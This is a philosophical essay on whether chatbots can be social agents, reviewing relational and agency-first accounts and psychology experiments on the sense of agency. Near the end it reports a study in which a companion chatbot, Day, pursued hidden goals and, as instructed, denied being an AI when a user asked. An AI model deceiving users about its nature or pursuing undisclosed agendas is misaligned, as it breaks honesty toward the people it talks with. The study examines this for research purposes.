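Suppose a company uses the same language model to run a search page and a companion chatbot. The search page answers in full sentences and accepts follow-up questions. One user types "pharmacy open Sunday", reads the reply, adds "with parking" and closes the page. Another user tells the companion that she has to collect her father's prescription on Sunday and is worried about him.

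The two products might differ in what they can do. The company could instruct the search page to respond only to requests for information, so it would not respond to anything about the worried daughter. It would then fail AbuMusab's condition about unforeseen turns, which the companion would meet. As with the companion and the advertising tool, the social agent could not be the model alone.

A harder case is a search page that can converse as well as the companion and would reply to the daughter just as well if she wrote to it. The only difference is how people use the two. If acceptance is necessary, the companion is a social agent and the search page is not, although both would give the same reply to the same message. If capacity is enough, they have the same status, and most users of the search page just never start a conversation. The second result is easier to accept, because a librarian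 can still converse even if visitors only ask him where the atlases are.

A product's label, such as "companion" or "search", is therefore not evidence for or against its social agency. To compare the two products, one would have to send them the same unexpected message.

### Strasser's criterion

Strasser considers artificial agents social interaction partners if they add to "a reciprocal exchange of social information" by using socio-cognitive abilities. These are the skills we use to deal with one another, such as anticipating what someone will do next. This criterion depends more on what happens in an exchange than on public acceptance.

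Strasser's criterion can distinguish the two products even when they have the same capacities, because it concerns how a chatbot uses a capacity, whereas AbuMusab's account concerns whether the chatbot has it. A request for a pharmacy with parking and the list that comes back both involve little social information. But if the daughter's replies become shorter and the companion asks whether she would like to stop talking about her father, it has responded to something about her and told her something that affects what she says next. On this view, the same chatbot could be a social partner in one conversation and little more than a reference book in another, depending on what it does in each and not on what the public thinks.

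To apply the criterion to machines, we need to know what these abilities consist of in something that may have no beliefs or feelings. Strasser's 2024 talk *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* drew on theories that psychologists and philosophers had developed for infants and animals. One is Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's theory of "minimal mindreading", in which a creature anticipates what others will do through automatic, nonverbal processes. The theory suits a creature that can't yet talk, and it will need some adapting for a chatbot, which may have access to other people's behaviour only through words.

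Strasser also uses a minimal sense of commitment, from John Michael and colleagues. Commitment between adults normally combines one person's expectation with the other's motivation, but in this minimal sense either can be enough. Strasser allows that in the most minimal case only the human has it. A student might expect her chatbot to ask how her exam went, and feel let down when it doesn't, even though the chatbot has no sense of being committed. This requirement is very weak, since commuters also feel let down by a late bus, which is not their partner. So the case for calling a chatbot a social agent has to depend mainly on whether it anticipates its user and exchanges social information with her.

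Strasser agrees with AbuMusab that a social agent needs agency plus something else. Her paper *From tools to social agents* takes joint action as the model of social interaction and discusses minimal conditions for both agency and coordination. Unlike AbuMusab's chapter, *The AI-Stance*, which she wrote with Michael Wilby, also examines why people deny that machines are agents. On their reading, Davidson thought beliefs come only in large, coherent networks, so a man cannot intend to pour a cup of coffee unless he also believes that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. Strasser and Wilby reply that children develop such networks gradually and interact socially before the networks are complete. Searle thinks mental states are as biological as digestion, and they reply that living beings may have only one of several possible ways to be agents.

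From this they conclude that we should assume by default that some artificial systems can act jointly with people. This is premature, because dismissing two objections does not show that any system has the necessary abilities, and we would still want some evidence of them. Strasser's criterion is a better guide than the default assumption because it specifies what to look for.

### Quasi-social interaction

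Some exchanges with chatbots may be neither tool use nor interaction with a social partner. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) explore this middle ground and discuss whether future language models might become junior participants in joint actions. A four-year-old who helps her father bake a cake is a junior participant. He plans, measures and watches the oven while she stirs, but they are still baking together.

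Strasser describes a quasi-social interaction as one in which the human uses social skills and the machine has features that make this more than pretence. Swearing at a printer doesn't qualify, because nothing about the printer makes it a suitable target. Thanking a chatbot for a tactful question might qualify, because the question responded to what the user had said. People who doubt that chatbots are agents can use this category to say that the user is doing something partly social, without calling the chatbot a social agent. But the category doesn't fully avoid the question of agency, because Strasser and Schwitzgebel also consider attributing "quasi-social agency" to the chatbot itself.

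Strasser raises an objection to adding a third category between tool use and full social interaction. Other interactions may fall between the new category and either of the original two. She prefers a gradual scale that runs from mere tool use, through social interaction with machines, animals and infants, to interaction between adults.

A single scale also has a problem, because it puts every machine below every animal. A chatbot can discuss a user's divorce and his dog can't, but the dog comes to find him when he cries. AbuMusab's separate dimensions handle this more easily, since the dog could rank higher on one and the chatbot on another. *Carving Up Participation* (Zebrowski and McGraw, 2022) also favours gradations, and uses the idea of "sociomorphing", in which people perceive the social capacities a non-human system really has instead of imagining human ones.

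Others reject the middle category for machines. Franda and Sansò (2025) hold in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents* that young children and animals can be quasi-social because their emotions help them connect with others, even though they lack adult thought. Artificial systems have no emotions. Franda and Sansò explore the view that these systems act with purpose but cannot enter genuine social relations, which would make them agents but not social agents. They can accept everything AbuMusab assumes about agency and still reject his conclusion.

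Friendship plausibly requires emotions, but it is less plausible that every social action does. Franda and Sansò mention automated systems that trade on the stock market, and trading is usually considered social. Two people can trade shares without knowing or caring who is on the other side, and a stranger can give you directions without feeling anything for you. AbuMusab claims only that chatbots can converse, so an argument about genuine connection counts against him only if conversation requires such a connection.

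Schmidt and Loidolt distinguish four kinds of interaction, partly by whether the human and the machine share a goal and whether people fully anticipated what the machine would do. In coordination, each pursues its own goal and takes account of the other, as two cars do at a junction. In collaboration, they share a goal set by the human, and people programmed the machine's possible moves in advance. In cooperation, the human also sets the goal, but people did not foresee everything the machine might do. Social partnership requires participants who are broadly equal. A chatbot that helps a man write his wedding speech seems to be cooperating, because he sets the goal and nobody planned its suggestions.

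To make room for these distinctions, they set a very low standard for agency. A wind-up toy is not an agent, but an electric toy car programmed to steer in certain ways is one in a limited sense, because it processes information and follows rules that it may fail to meet. They explain that if the definition of agency excluded machines, machines could only ever be tools, and there would be no point in asking whether one could be a partner. On this standard, a chatbot passes the first step of the priority thesis, but so does the toy car. The man with the wedding speech still doesn't know whether the chatbot will keep his jokes to itself until the wedding, as he would expect a partner to.

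## Views that put social relations first

Some sociologists and anthropologists think agency is something people grant each other, not something each person has alone. They would tell the man with the wedding speech to study the people around the chatbot, rather than what it does, to find out whether it is a partner. If they are right, nobody can follow AbuMusab's advice to establish a chatbot's agency before turning to its social relations.

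### Agency as something that others grant

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that agency emerges from social interactions and is not a property that anyone could locate or measure in an individual. They say it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They also criticise Symons and Abumusab for still treating agency as something an individual "has".

Part of the evidence comes from grammar. In English, "the boy" looks the same in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Languages with ergative marking use a different form for the boy who throws than for the boy who falls. Anthropologists can learn from such markers who and what a community treats as an agent, and Alessandro Duranti has studied them in Samoan. Timaite and Castelle also cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who would rather study how a culture shapes agency at a particular time and place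 than ask who has more or less of it, which she doesn't think is a useful question.

N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. A bus driver who waits for a late passenger has flexibility because she controls the bus, waits in order to pick him up, and can foresee that the other passengers will grumble. She is accountable because the passengers can blame her and ask for her reasons. She may also have a right to wait and a duty to keep to the timetable. This kind of accountability requires other people.

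Timaite and Castelle then checked six definitions of an agent that AI researchers had published between 1993 and 1997. All six included control over behaviour and the ability to design that behaviour for a purpose. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's also included anticipating others' reactions and a form of accountability, the expectation that agents return favours. Timaite and Castelle hold that agency means nothing without social accountability. If they are right, the other five definitions leave out something essential.

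They suggest asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame or praise the agent, consider it answerable for what it did, or give it a gift and expect one in return. In 2025, they thought such questions would sound absurd. Blame seemed pointless because the models did not go on learning after training, and a model's explanation of an earlier answer may have little to do with how it produced that answer. The point about blame is weaker for products that keep notes, since an assistant that booked the wrong train might record the user's complaint and check the date next time. The question about gifts is no easier. A companion bot can thank a user for family pictures, but few users would call it ungrateful if it never sent anything back.

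The fact that accountability depends on other people doesn't show that agency does. The grammatical evidence shows whom speakers describe as agents, and descriptions can be wrong. If a language gave the storm in "the storm broke the window" the same form as the boy in "the boy broke the window with a rock", that would show how its speakers talk about storms, not that storms act. The sponge larva also finds its place on the reef whether or not anyone holds it to account. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the larva has some flexibility but is not an agent in their sense. Their kind of agency would then be a demanding one, and a simpler kind could still come before social life.

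Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, because people may then blame the models instead of the companies. The warning is useful but fits badly with their theory. If people's ascriptions create agency, a company that persuaded everyone would have made its claim true. They could still condemn the company for escaping blame, but they could hardly accuse it of deceiving anyone about what its product was. Their best answer is that talk of AI agency makes sense only once people consistently hold the systems accountable or the law does, and that neither has happened yet, but a long enough campaign might bring about both.

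Even if agency arose only in interaction, being an agent would still be necessary for being a social agent, as the priority thesis says. But social interaction would then explain agency, rather than the reverse, and a philosopher could not tell whether a chatbot is an agent by examining it on its own.

### Mead and Brandom on selves and reasoners

Philosophers put social relations first long before chatbots existed. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead argued in *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934) that people have selves only because they take part in social exchange. He began with two dogs about to fight, each shifting its position in response to the other. Mead called this a conversation of gestures, though neither dog means anything by its movements.

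For Mead, a gesture gains meaning when the person making it can respond to it as the other person will. A man who asks someone to bring a visitor a chair is also inclined to fetch it, and may do so if the other person is slow. Children develop this ability by playing at being a parent or a shopkeeper, and later through organised games. In baseball, a child has to know what everyone else on the field expects of her. Mead thinks she comes to have a self by learning, over time, to look at her own conduct as others would and change it.

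Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives a similar account of reasoners. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. A person who calls a thing red also commits herself to saying that it is coloured and that it is not green, and others may ask how she knows. They keep track of what she has committed herself to and what she is entitled to claim. According to Brandom, to be a reasoner is to have this kind of status among people who give and ask for reasons.

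If social relations come first, a chatbot's status as a social agent would depend partly on whether people hold it to what it has written. A user can ask a chatbot why it called a mushroom edible, and can reject the reason it gives. During the conversation, she treats it much as she would a person who had made the same claim. But if she eats the mushroom and falls ill, she will probably blame the company or herself, and the chatbot will lose no standing with anyone else.

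Mead and Brandom are explaining advanced abilities, such as reflecting on one's own conduct and answering for a claim. Neither gives us a reason to think that all agency is social. Mead's dogs are doing something before either has a self, and Brandom distinguishes reasoners from animals that perceive and respond to things without reasons.

### Who takes part in the first interactions

Anyone who holds that all agency comes from interaction has to explain who is interacting. If Ann is an agent only because Ben treats her as one, then Ben must already be an agent, because treating her as one is something he does. If he owes his agency to Carla, the same question arises about her. Barandiaran and his co-authors used a similar regress to argue that an agent's individuality could not come from an observer.

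One way to avoid the circularity is to say that Ann and Ben make each other agents at the same moment, just as two people become opponents when they sit down to a game of chess. The chess case is not circular, because both people could move the pieces before they sat down. But to treat each other as anything, Ann and Ben would already need an ability that looks very much like agency.

A more promising answer is that agency developed so gradually that there was no first agent, just as there was no first speaker of French. We then don't have to find one creature that started the process, but we still have to describe the creatures that were interacting before any of them counted as an agent. Brandom imagines a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf. The others beat anyone who goes in without one. Such beatings could help to create rules before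 anybody could state a rule, but the creatures giving the beatings are already acting.

Timaite and Castelle quote the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues as saying that "not all entities can grant agency". They give the example of driverless cars, which California licensed and later stopped. The law gave officials the authority to do this, but it could not have given them the ability to read an application and decide on it. If others had granted that ability too, we would have to ask how those others came to have it.

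The regress shows that not all agency can come from other agents. But people are already agents, so it leaves open whether they could turn a chatbot into one. The unelected founders of a tennis club could likewise elect everyone who joined later.

Club membership is a status, though, not an ability. A club could elect a cat as a member, but the cat still couldn't vote. Likewise, if an agent is something that acts, people can't make a chatbot an agent by agreeing to treat it as one. They can give it a role in which its actions would matter, but whether it acts depends on what it can do.

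### Standing that comes from relations

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel defended another kind of relational view in two books published in 2012. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2014) calls it "social relationism" and argues against it. He imagines a robot gardener that shows convincing signs of distress when its owner treats it harshly because the lawn isn't good enough. Is the robot really suffering, and is the owner doing anything wrong? As Torrance presents the relational view, neither question has a correct answer apart from the attitudes that society comes to adopt. He thinks society could be wrong about both.

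These questions are about whether the robot feels anything and whether its owner owes it anything, not about whether it acts. A patient in a deep coma does nothing, yet her nurses owe her care, and her family's relationship with her may be part of the reason. A robot could likewise gain moral standing through its relationships without being an agent. So someone can accept both a relational view of moral standing and the priority thesis. The two conflict only if the relational view also covers agency.

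One of Gunkel's arguments could be extended in that way. He often returns to the problem of other minds, which is that nobody can directly observe anyone else's experience. If we can't check what is going on inside others, we can't settle their inner properties before deciding how to treat them. Such an argument would also count against AbuMusab's order of inquiry, at least if agency depended on hidden mental states.

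Torrance replies that a question can be hard to answer and still have an answer. Astronomers may argue for years about signs of life in a distant solar system, but whether life exists there doesn't depend on their argument. He also thinks the problem of other minds relies on a mistaken picture of experience as something hidden behind behaviour. We can see that a friend is sad without inferring it from her face, because people grow up in close contact with one another.

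Torrance's main objection to social relationism is that it leaves no room for mistakes. If a society wrongly believes that its robots suffer, it may spend resources on them that people need. If it wrongly believes that they don't, it may let a great many of them suffer. He sees a similar danger with moral agency. People who attribute too much responsibility to a machine may overlook the designers and users who deserve the blame, and people who attribute too little may blame humans for what the machine did. These judgments can be mistaken only if there are facts about suffering and responsibility that don't depend on what the society believes.

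He also imagines a convention of intelligent robots, centuries from now, debating whether humans are conscious. Some delegates say there is no fact of the matter. A human listener would find this hard to accept, because few things are more obvious to her than that she has experiences. We can adapt the example to agency. If the delegates voted that humans were not agents, and a woman stood up to object, her standing up would be an action, whatever the result of the vote.

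The adapted example is less decisive, because philosophers agree much more about what it is to be in pain than about what it is to act. The robots might be using "agent" in a narrower sense. Social decisions such as their vote can affect which facts we use the word "agent" for, but they cannot change whether the woman controls her own movements or has reasons for them.

Torrance accepts that social life shapes people's minds and that we learn to recognise and describe our feelings by living with others, but he adds that social life also depends on those feelings. Hunger, fear and affection give people reasons to live together, and they depend on bodies and brains that no society invented. He also grants that the relational view is better at explaining why people so readily treat machines as human. That makes it a good theory of how chatbots come to be accepted, but it does not establish whether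 they act.

Holohan and colleagues, who write about chatbots in psychotherapy, think of agency as emerging between the patient and the chatbot. This can mean several things. For example, a patient who has been afraid to phone her brother for a year might practise the call with a chatbot and then ring him. She may have gained some agency, because she can now do something she couldn't do before. Or we might say that she and the chatbot worked out together what she would tell him. Neither description requires the chatbot to be an agent, since a patient can also find the courage to call by writing in a diary.

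Unlike the diary, the chatbot replies. When the patient says that her brother will hang up, the chatbot may ask what she would do then, and she may realise that she could ring again. The question helps because of what she has just written, which is a reason to study the whole exchange if we want to know why she improved. To conclude that the chatbot became an agent during the exchange, we would need evidence that it could do something by the end that it couldn't do at the start, but the story describes a change only in the patient.

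### The interlocutor automaton

Critics who deny that chatbots are agents need another way to describe what happens in a chat. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton". It is an automaton because it can carry out long sequences of operations without human help but does not set its own norms. It is an interlocutor both because it can keep up its side of a conversation and because it is a go-between that connects its user with the enormous body of writing in its training data. They also describe it as a "library-that-talks".

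Their description relies on a distinction between operations and actions. A machine performs operations, which other people can describe by their results, while an agent performs actions, which have a purpose for the agent itself. They use "task" for anything that a machine can do as an operation and a person can do as an action, such as translating a letter. They list roles that either can fill, including calculator, writer, painter and interlocutor.

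They explain how talking to an automaton can be a real experience of conversation by drawing on theories that compare social understanding to dancing with a partner. They reject the opposite picture, in which it is like working out a move in a chess game by post. In a conversation, people keep starting things they expect someone else to finish, as when a question calls for an answer. If the other person is absent, we can sometimes supply the missing half ourselves, as someone might when she spends a whole shower arguing with her sister, who is at work.

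ChatGPT's replies come from outside the user, though the user supplies part of what makes them seem to come from somebody. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that there is no real agent on the other side. But they think the conversational experience is in a sense real, because the user acts as if there were an agent.

The comparison with an imaginary sister is limited, because the sister can't tell the woman in the shower anything the woman doesn't already know or guess. A chatbot with a copy of the woman's lease can point out that it lets her leave after six months, and she may decide to move as a result. So the chatbot contributes something she did not imagine, even if she does imagine that someone is contributing it.

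Barandiaran and Almendros separate taking part in a conversation from being an agent, but they don't call their automaton a social agent, so their view doesn't refute the priority thesis. Torrance made a similar distinction in 2014, when he wrote that machines could interact socially before they had the experiences and bodies that social life depends on. In his view, only the human partner in such an interaction had any social concern.

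The account is a bigger problem for Symons and Abumusab's inference from conversation to agency, since Barandiaran and Almendros can agree that there are two interlocutors but deny that there are two agents. It is also a problem for AbuMusab, because if an automaton can converse, then the ability to converse doesn't make anything a social agent.

He could answer that the difference between an operation and an action depends on conditions for agency that he doesn't accept. Someone who accepts looser conditions can say that the chatbot acts when it points out the clause in the lease. He would be right that calling the chatbot an "automaton" adds no new evidence against its agency. The label is useful to people who already think the chatbot isn't an agent, because it lets them admit how much the chatbot contributes.

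A participant that isn't an agent may be limited in what it can do. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it will remind her to take her pills at eight. If it is connected to her calendar, the reminder may well arrive, and a user who only wants the reminder doesn't need the chatbot to be an agent. If the chatbot is an automaton and the reminder doesn't arrive, it has failed her only as an alarm clock would, and nobody has broken a promise to her unless the company made one through the chatbot. The priority thesis is about cases where a user wants someone to be bound by a promise, which requires an agent.

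### Group life and infancy

Evolution and childhood may seem to favour the social view, since human beings have never developed their minds alone. AbuMusab cites theories about the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which is largely responsible for our social capacities, including language. On these theories, living in groups helped our ancestors survive, and group life then favoured those with a larger prefrontal cortex.

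AbuMusab uses this evidence to claim that our ancestors were social before they had the full set of advanced mental states. He says only that "some theories suggest" this, and groups and brains may also have grown together, each contributing to the other's growth. Either possibility is enough for his argument, because in neither case did the full set of mental states come first.

Evolutionary history could also support the view that social relations create agency, since it suggests that group life produced some of our most advanced abilities. But the animals that came to live in groups could already find food and run from danger. Barandiaran and Almendros remark that minds arose in nature from the evolution of agency. The two claims are compatible if simple agency came first and group life later favoured the ability to plan, argue and make promises.

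In some organisms, cooperation produces a new agent. The amoebae of certain slime moulds live separately while there is food. When they starve, thousands gather into a slug that crawls toward light. There is a good case for calling the slug an agent on a minimal account of agency, and it exists only because the amoebae cooperated. But each amoeba hunted bacteria on its own before it joined the others, so this agent, too, came from things that already had some agency.

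Babies begin both to act and to respond to people so early that it is difficult to say which comes first. Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer reported in 1980 that babies up to three days old changed how they sucked on a teat when this let them hear their mother's voice instead of another woman's. The babies were controlling something in their surroundings, as an agent does, to hear a particular person's voice. Carolyn Rovee-Collier found that babies only a few months old kicked more when a ribbon connected their ankle to a mobile that moved. Although they seemed to be acting without a partner, these babies had already spent months being fed, held and talked to.

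Young babies may also notice whether someone is responding to them. In 1985, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen let mothers and babies of about two months see each other over a live video link. They then showed each baby a recording of its mother from earlier in the exchange. She smiled and talked as before, but no longer in response to the baby, and the babies became distressed or turned away. Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. If the finding is right, even very early social contact depends on each side responding to the other, which is hard to explain unless the baby is doing something too.

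Parents also treat babies as more capable than they are. A newborn cries because she is hungry, without meaning to tell anyone. Her father says, "You want your milk, don't you?" and brings it. After some months, she may cry to make him come. Mead's theory fits this well, because the father's response turned her cry into a way of calling him. But he could talk to a doll in the same way for years and it would never call him. The baby learns from his replies because she can already feel hunger, notice what follows her crying and change what she does.

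Minimal agency may be required for social interaction, and social interaction may be required for the kind of agency that includes making promises and answering for them. These claims are compatible because they are about different kinds of agency. A baby, for example, could need some simple agency to benefit from other people and still owe her more advanced agency to them.

This reconciliation gives less support to the view that chatbots can be social agents than it might seem to. If the agency that must come first is the kind a bacterium has, critics such as Barandiaran and Almendros will say that chatbots lack it. If it is the kind that people acquire from one another, a chatbot would first have to take part in social life to acquire it, so AbuMusab could not require it from the start.

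The history of living things also can't prove that social agency requires minimal agency, since an earlier stage need not be a condition of a later one. A language model learned to converse from what social beings had written, without first looking for food or crying for a parent. Human evolution doesn't show that a chatbot can't converse, just as bird evolution doesn't show that a hot-air balloon can't fly. Those who think that chatbots also need minimal agency must explain what they need it for. The most likely answer is promising, because whoever makes a promise must still be there when it is time to keep it.

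## What users' reactions can show

People's reactions to a chatbot might be evidence that it is an agent, just as coughing in a theatre is evidence of smoke, but treating it as an agent does not make it one. Researchers have measured three reactions, often under the name "social agency". The first is attributing agency to a machine, which means believing or saying that it does things on purpose. The second is treating it socially, for example by being polite to it. The third is a change in people's own sense of acting when they do something together with a machine.

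Users can treat a machine socially without believing that it is an agent. In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people follow rules of politeness with computers even though they know that computers have no feelings or motives. Conversely, a passenger may think that a self-driving car makes its own decisions but never speak to it.

### Perceived and actual social agency

Jackson and Williams, in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, found the terms "social agent" and "social agency" in at least 45 papers from one robotics conference between 2011 and 2020. Many researchers never defined the terms, and their measures varied widely. One team asked people how trustworthy, intelligent and intentional a robot seemed, another recorded where people looked, and a third asked whether the robot was "real" and "like a living creature". Someone might trust a robot because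 it never does anything unexpected, or find it lifelike because of its rubber skin, without thinking that it acts.

Jackson and Williams define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change without an immediate prompt from them, and can learn, meaning that its experiences change how it responds later. A social agent can also threaten or affirm someone's "face", which includes the person's wish for approval and their claim to freedom from imposition. For example, a robot can affirm a student's face by praising her essay or threaten it by ordering her out of its way.

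Jackson and Williams argue that nobody can say whether a robot has social agency without specifying what information about the robot they are using. A user sees how the robot moves and hears what it says, while a developer also knows the algorithms behind its behaviour. They suggest that "perceived" social agency is social agency judged from the user's information, and "actual" social agency is social agency judged from the developer's.

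One example is SnackBot, a robot that delivered snacks over several months. It moved around by itself, but a human operator chose its destinations, moved its head and mouth, and picked its remarks from prepared scripts. It was a social agent for the person waiting for a snack, but not an agent for its developers. From the developers' perspective, the robot and its operator together might still count as a social agent because the operator is one.

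A customer who thinks SnackBot chose its own joke is wrong, and a developer can correct her. But Jackson and Williams think SnackBot would still not be an agent to its developers if software had picked the jokes, because its behaviour would follow from deterministic algorithms. They no longer count a robot as adapting once we can see the algorithm that governs its learning. This conclusion depends on their definition as well as the developer's knowledge. A complete description of the customer's brain might make her look just as rule-bound, but few people would conclude that she isn't an agent.

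Symons and Abumusab give a more general reason not to assume that developers' judgments are accurate. They say whether machine agency comes in degrees is a philosophical question, not just an engineering one. They also think technologists tend to blur the difference between what people do and what machines do. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2022 that he was a "stochastic parrot" and so were his readers. Critics had used the phrase for language models, which they saw as stringing words together by probability. Knowing how a program works evidently doesn't settle how different it is from a person.

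Jackson and Williams describe a level of knowledge between the user's and the developer's, held by someone who knows which parts control a robot but not how each part works. To such a person, a robot that does its own computing might count as an agent, but one that a person or another machine controls remotely could not be an agent by itself. By the same rule, a chatbot app on a phone would not be an agent if the model runs on a distant server, though the app and the server together might be. Jackson and Williams think that participants in an experiment may have this level of knowledge once the researchers have explained how the robot worked.

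### The sense of having acted

In *Social Agency as a continuum*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020) use "social agency" for something a person experiences. They start from the sense of agency, the feeling of being responsible for your own actions and their effects. You have it when you press a switch and a light comes on. Social agency is the same feeling in situations where other people play a part.

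Researchers use the word "social" for effects on another person, such as making a friend laugh at your joke; for joint action, such as moving a sofa together; and for contexts in which someone is merely present while you act. These can occur together, since two people moving a sofa also affect each other's movements. A chat with a chatbot might involve all three. For example, a user might get an answer to her question, work with the chatbot on a letter, and word her requests more carefully because something seems to be listening.

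Symons and Abumusab cite Silver and colleagues to support the view that social agency has several dimensions. But those dimensions describe a human's experience of acting. A chatbot could have social agency in this sense only if it had such an experience too, and these studies did not test whether any machine does.

People's sense of agency tends to be stronger when they cooperate with someone and weaker when someone acts independently of them. In one experiment that Silver and colleagues describe, people who believed they were interacting with another person gave lower ratings of their own agency. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the presence of a robot can have the same effect. A weaker sense of agency therefore doesn't show whether the companion is an agent.

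Researchers can ask people how far they caused something, or they can use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people press a key on purpose and a tone follows, they tend to judge the time between the two as shorter than it was. Obhi and Hall had one person press a key and another immediately do the same, and a tone sounded a fifth of a second after the first press. Both people showed binding, but only the one who had pressed first claimed to have caused the tone. Obhi and Hall concluded that the pair had automatically formed a joint identity, which psychologists call "we" agency.

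### The experiment with linked knobs

Grynszpan, Sahaï and colleagues (2019), in *The sense of agency in human-human vs human-robot joint action*, expected people to have a weaker sense of agency with a robot than with a human partner. Pairs of participants moved two linked knobs together, and each could feel the force the other used. Sometimes a robot took the partner's place, and nobody told the participants. The researchers measured intentional binding and asked participants how much they had contributed to the joint action.

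Participants thought they had contributed more when they had started the movement. Binding depended instead on the partner, and occurred with a human but not with the robot.

The researchers didn't announce the switch, so the participants presumably believed throughout that their partner was human. If so, their binding changed while their beliefs about the partner stayed the same, and the difference must have come from how the partner moved. This makes the experiment valuable, because a prejudice against robots could not explain the result. But it also means that measuring binding can't replace asking people what they believe about a machine.

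The result is compatible with the robot being an agent. The robot may have pushed back a little too late or too evenly for the movement to feel shared, and engineers could correct that without changing whether it is an agent. Silver and colleagues also point out that a causal link between a movement and a tone should produce some binding even without intention. Some psychologists would abandon the idea of "we" agency because they think it assumes more mental states than the evidence requires.

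Symons and Abumusab, citing Silver and colleagues, say that joint agency between humans and robots is hard to justify because people tend not to report a sense of it. But the lack of that feeling is poor evidence that nobody is cooperating. Two removal men who have worked together for twenty years may carry a piano downstairs without feeling it.

A machine's appearance can also affect the feeling. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, Sahaï, Caspar and colleagues (2022) had 28 people share a task with another human, a simple motor or a full humanoid robot. People's sense of agency, for both their own and their partner's actions, was much weaker with the motor than with a human, but stronger with the robot than with the motor. If giving a machine a human shape can strengthen the feeling, then the feeling is not a reliable guide to what the machine can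 do. Kleinert and colleagues' finding that labels affect closeness is a reason for similar caution about chatbots.

### From moving together to talking

These experiments tested movements and simple responses, and conversation may work differently. The people with the knobs pushed at the same time, which can make it hard to tell who caused what. Silver and colleagues think this uncertainty helps produce "we" agency. In a chat, the two sides normally take turns, and the screen shows who wrote each message.

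The timing also differs, because the tone in Obhi and Hall's experiment followed within a fraction of a second, while people expect a conversation partner to answer at his own pace. Silver and colleagues note that when someone reacts too quickly, we may feel less like the cause of the reaction. A chatbot that instantly answered a long message about a funeral might have that effect, or users might be so used to fast computers that it wouldn't.

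Unlike a tone, a reply also has content. When a user complains about her sister and the chatbot suggests phoning her, the user's sense of having caused the reply may depend more on what it says than on how soon it comes. According to Silver and colleagues, psychologists have done little research on social effects, the closest of their three topics to ordinary conversation. They suggest that asking an open question such as "How are you?" can weaken the speaker's sense of agency because so many answers are possible. If so, the sense of agency may be weak in many good conversations between people, and a weak sense of agency with a chatbot would not show that something was missing.

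### A month with a chatbot called Day

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied conversations directly. They built a companion chatbot, Day, and 22 adults with an average age of 24 chatted with it over about a month. The participants had to complete only eight five-minute sessions, but they spent an average of 3.4 hours talking to it.

Day had goals that the participants didn't know about. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the earlier conversations and produced a profile of the participant and a list of goals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote Day's messages. The researchers instructed Day to stay on a topic and ask deeper questions for part of the study, and to get bored and change the subject for the rest. Eighteen participants talked with both versions.

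Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers had instructed Day to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. At the end, the researchers interviewed each participant for about 40 minutes. They went through the participant's chats, showed excerpts from other people's, and finally revealed Day's goals and its profile of the participant.

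All three kinds of reaction appeared in the interviews. Half of the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. Thirteen always called Day "it", while the other nine sometimes used "he" or "she". One man joked to Day that he liked eating pencils, but stopped making such jokes because he felt as if he were being mean to someone. Twelve participants acted on Day's suggestions, including one who went to a bookstore with his girlfriend. One student felt less in control because Day asked so many questions that it seemed to be dragging her along.

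The revelation changed how every participant saw the conversations. The same student said it made her think that "Day was the mastermind of our conversation". Another participant said that people don't need to know how a vacuum cleaner works in order to vacuum. A third had believed that Day learned not to dig deeper, and found out that this version never did. Yet participants still spoke of what Day "wanted", and sixteen still credited it with adapting to them.

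By then, participants knew how the researchers had set Day up but not how its language models worked inside, which is roughly the intermediate knowledge that Jackson and Williams describe. We can't tell from their choice of words whether they had thought about it and still believed that Day wanted things, or spoke from habit, as people who know some astronomy still say that the sun goes down.

Day's goals came from one company's model and its words from another's, but participants attributed both to Day. Even if they were right that something had an agenda, their impression didn't show whether the agenda belonged to one of the models, the whole system or the people who wrote the instructions.

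Yun and colleagues conclude that agency emerges turn by turn between the user and the chatbot. The way they classified the interviews made this result likely. They recorded AI agency if a participant merely acknowledged one of Day's suggestions, and human agency as well if the participant acted on it. By this method, a driver who followed a satnav's directions would be sharing agency with it. The study is informative about how people perceive control in a conversation, which is its stated subject, but it gives little support to relational accounts of agency itself.

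### Acceptance by users

AbuMusab thinks our everyday idea of who belongs in the social world has already expanded to include companion chatbots such as Replika. This is a claim about people, so users' reactions are the right kind of evidence for it. But the evidence from Day's users is mixed. They described it variously as a tool, a therapist and a friend. One called it "its own entity", while another compared such systems with a calculator. A group of 22, many of them in their twenties, also can't show what a whole society accepts.

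It also matters which reactions count as acceptance. Politeness is not enough, because people can be polite to a computer without thinking that it belongs in the social world. Believing that machines have feelings is not enough either. Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, but a person could believe that a system feels pain without believing that it can hold a conversation. A better study would explain to a large and varied group how a chatbot works and then ask whether they consider it a party to the conversation. If most of them said yes, that would be good evidence of acceptance, though being accepted would not improve the chatbot's abilities, such as its ability to keep a secret.

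Users' reactions may also become less reliable evidence of agency as products improve. Symons and Abumusab expect unregulated market pressure to lead companies to make AI products that fool people in ways they find hard to detect. A company that tests several versions of a companion chatbot and keeps the one that seems most alive to users would be selecting for the impression of agency, whether or not any version was an agent.

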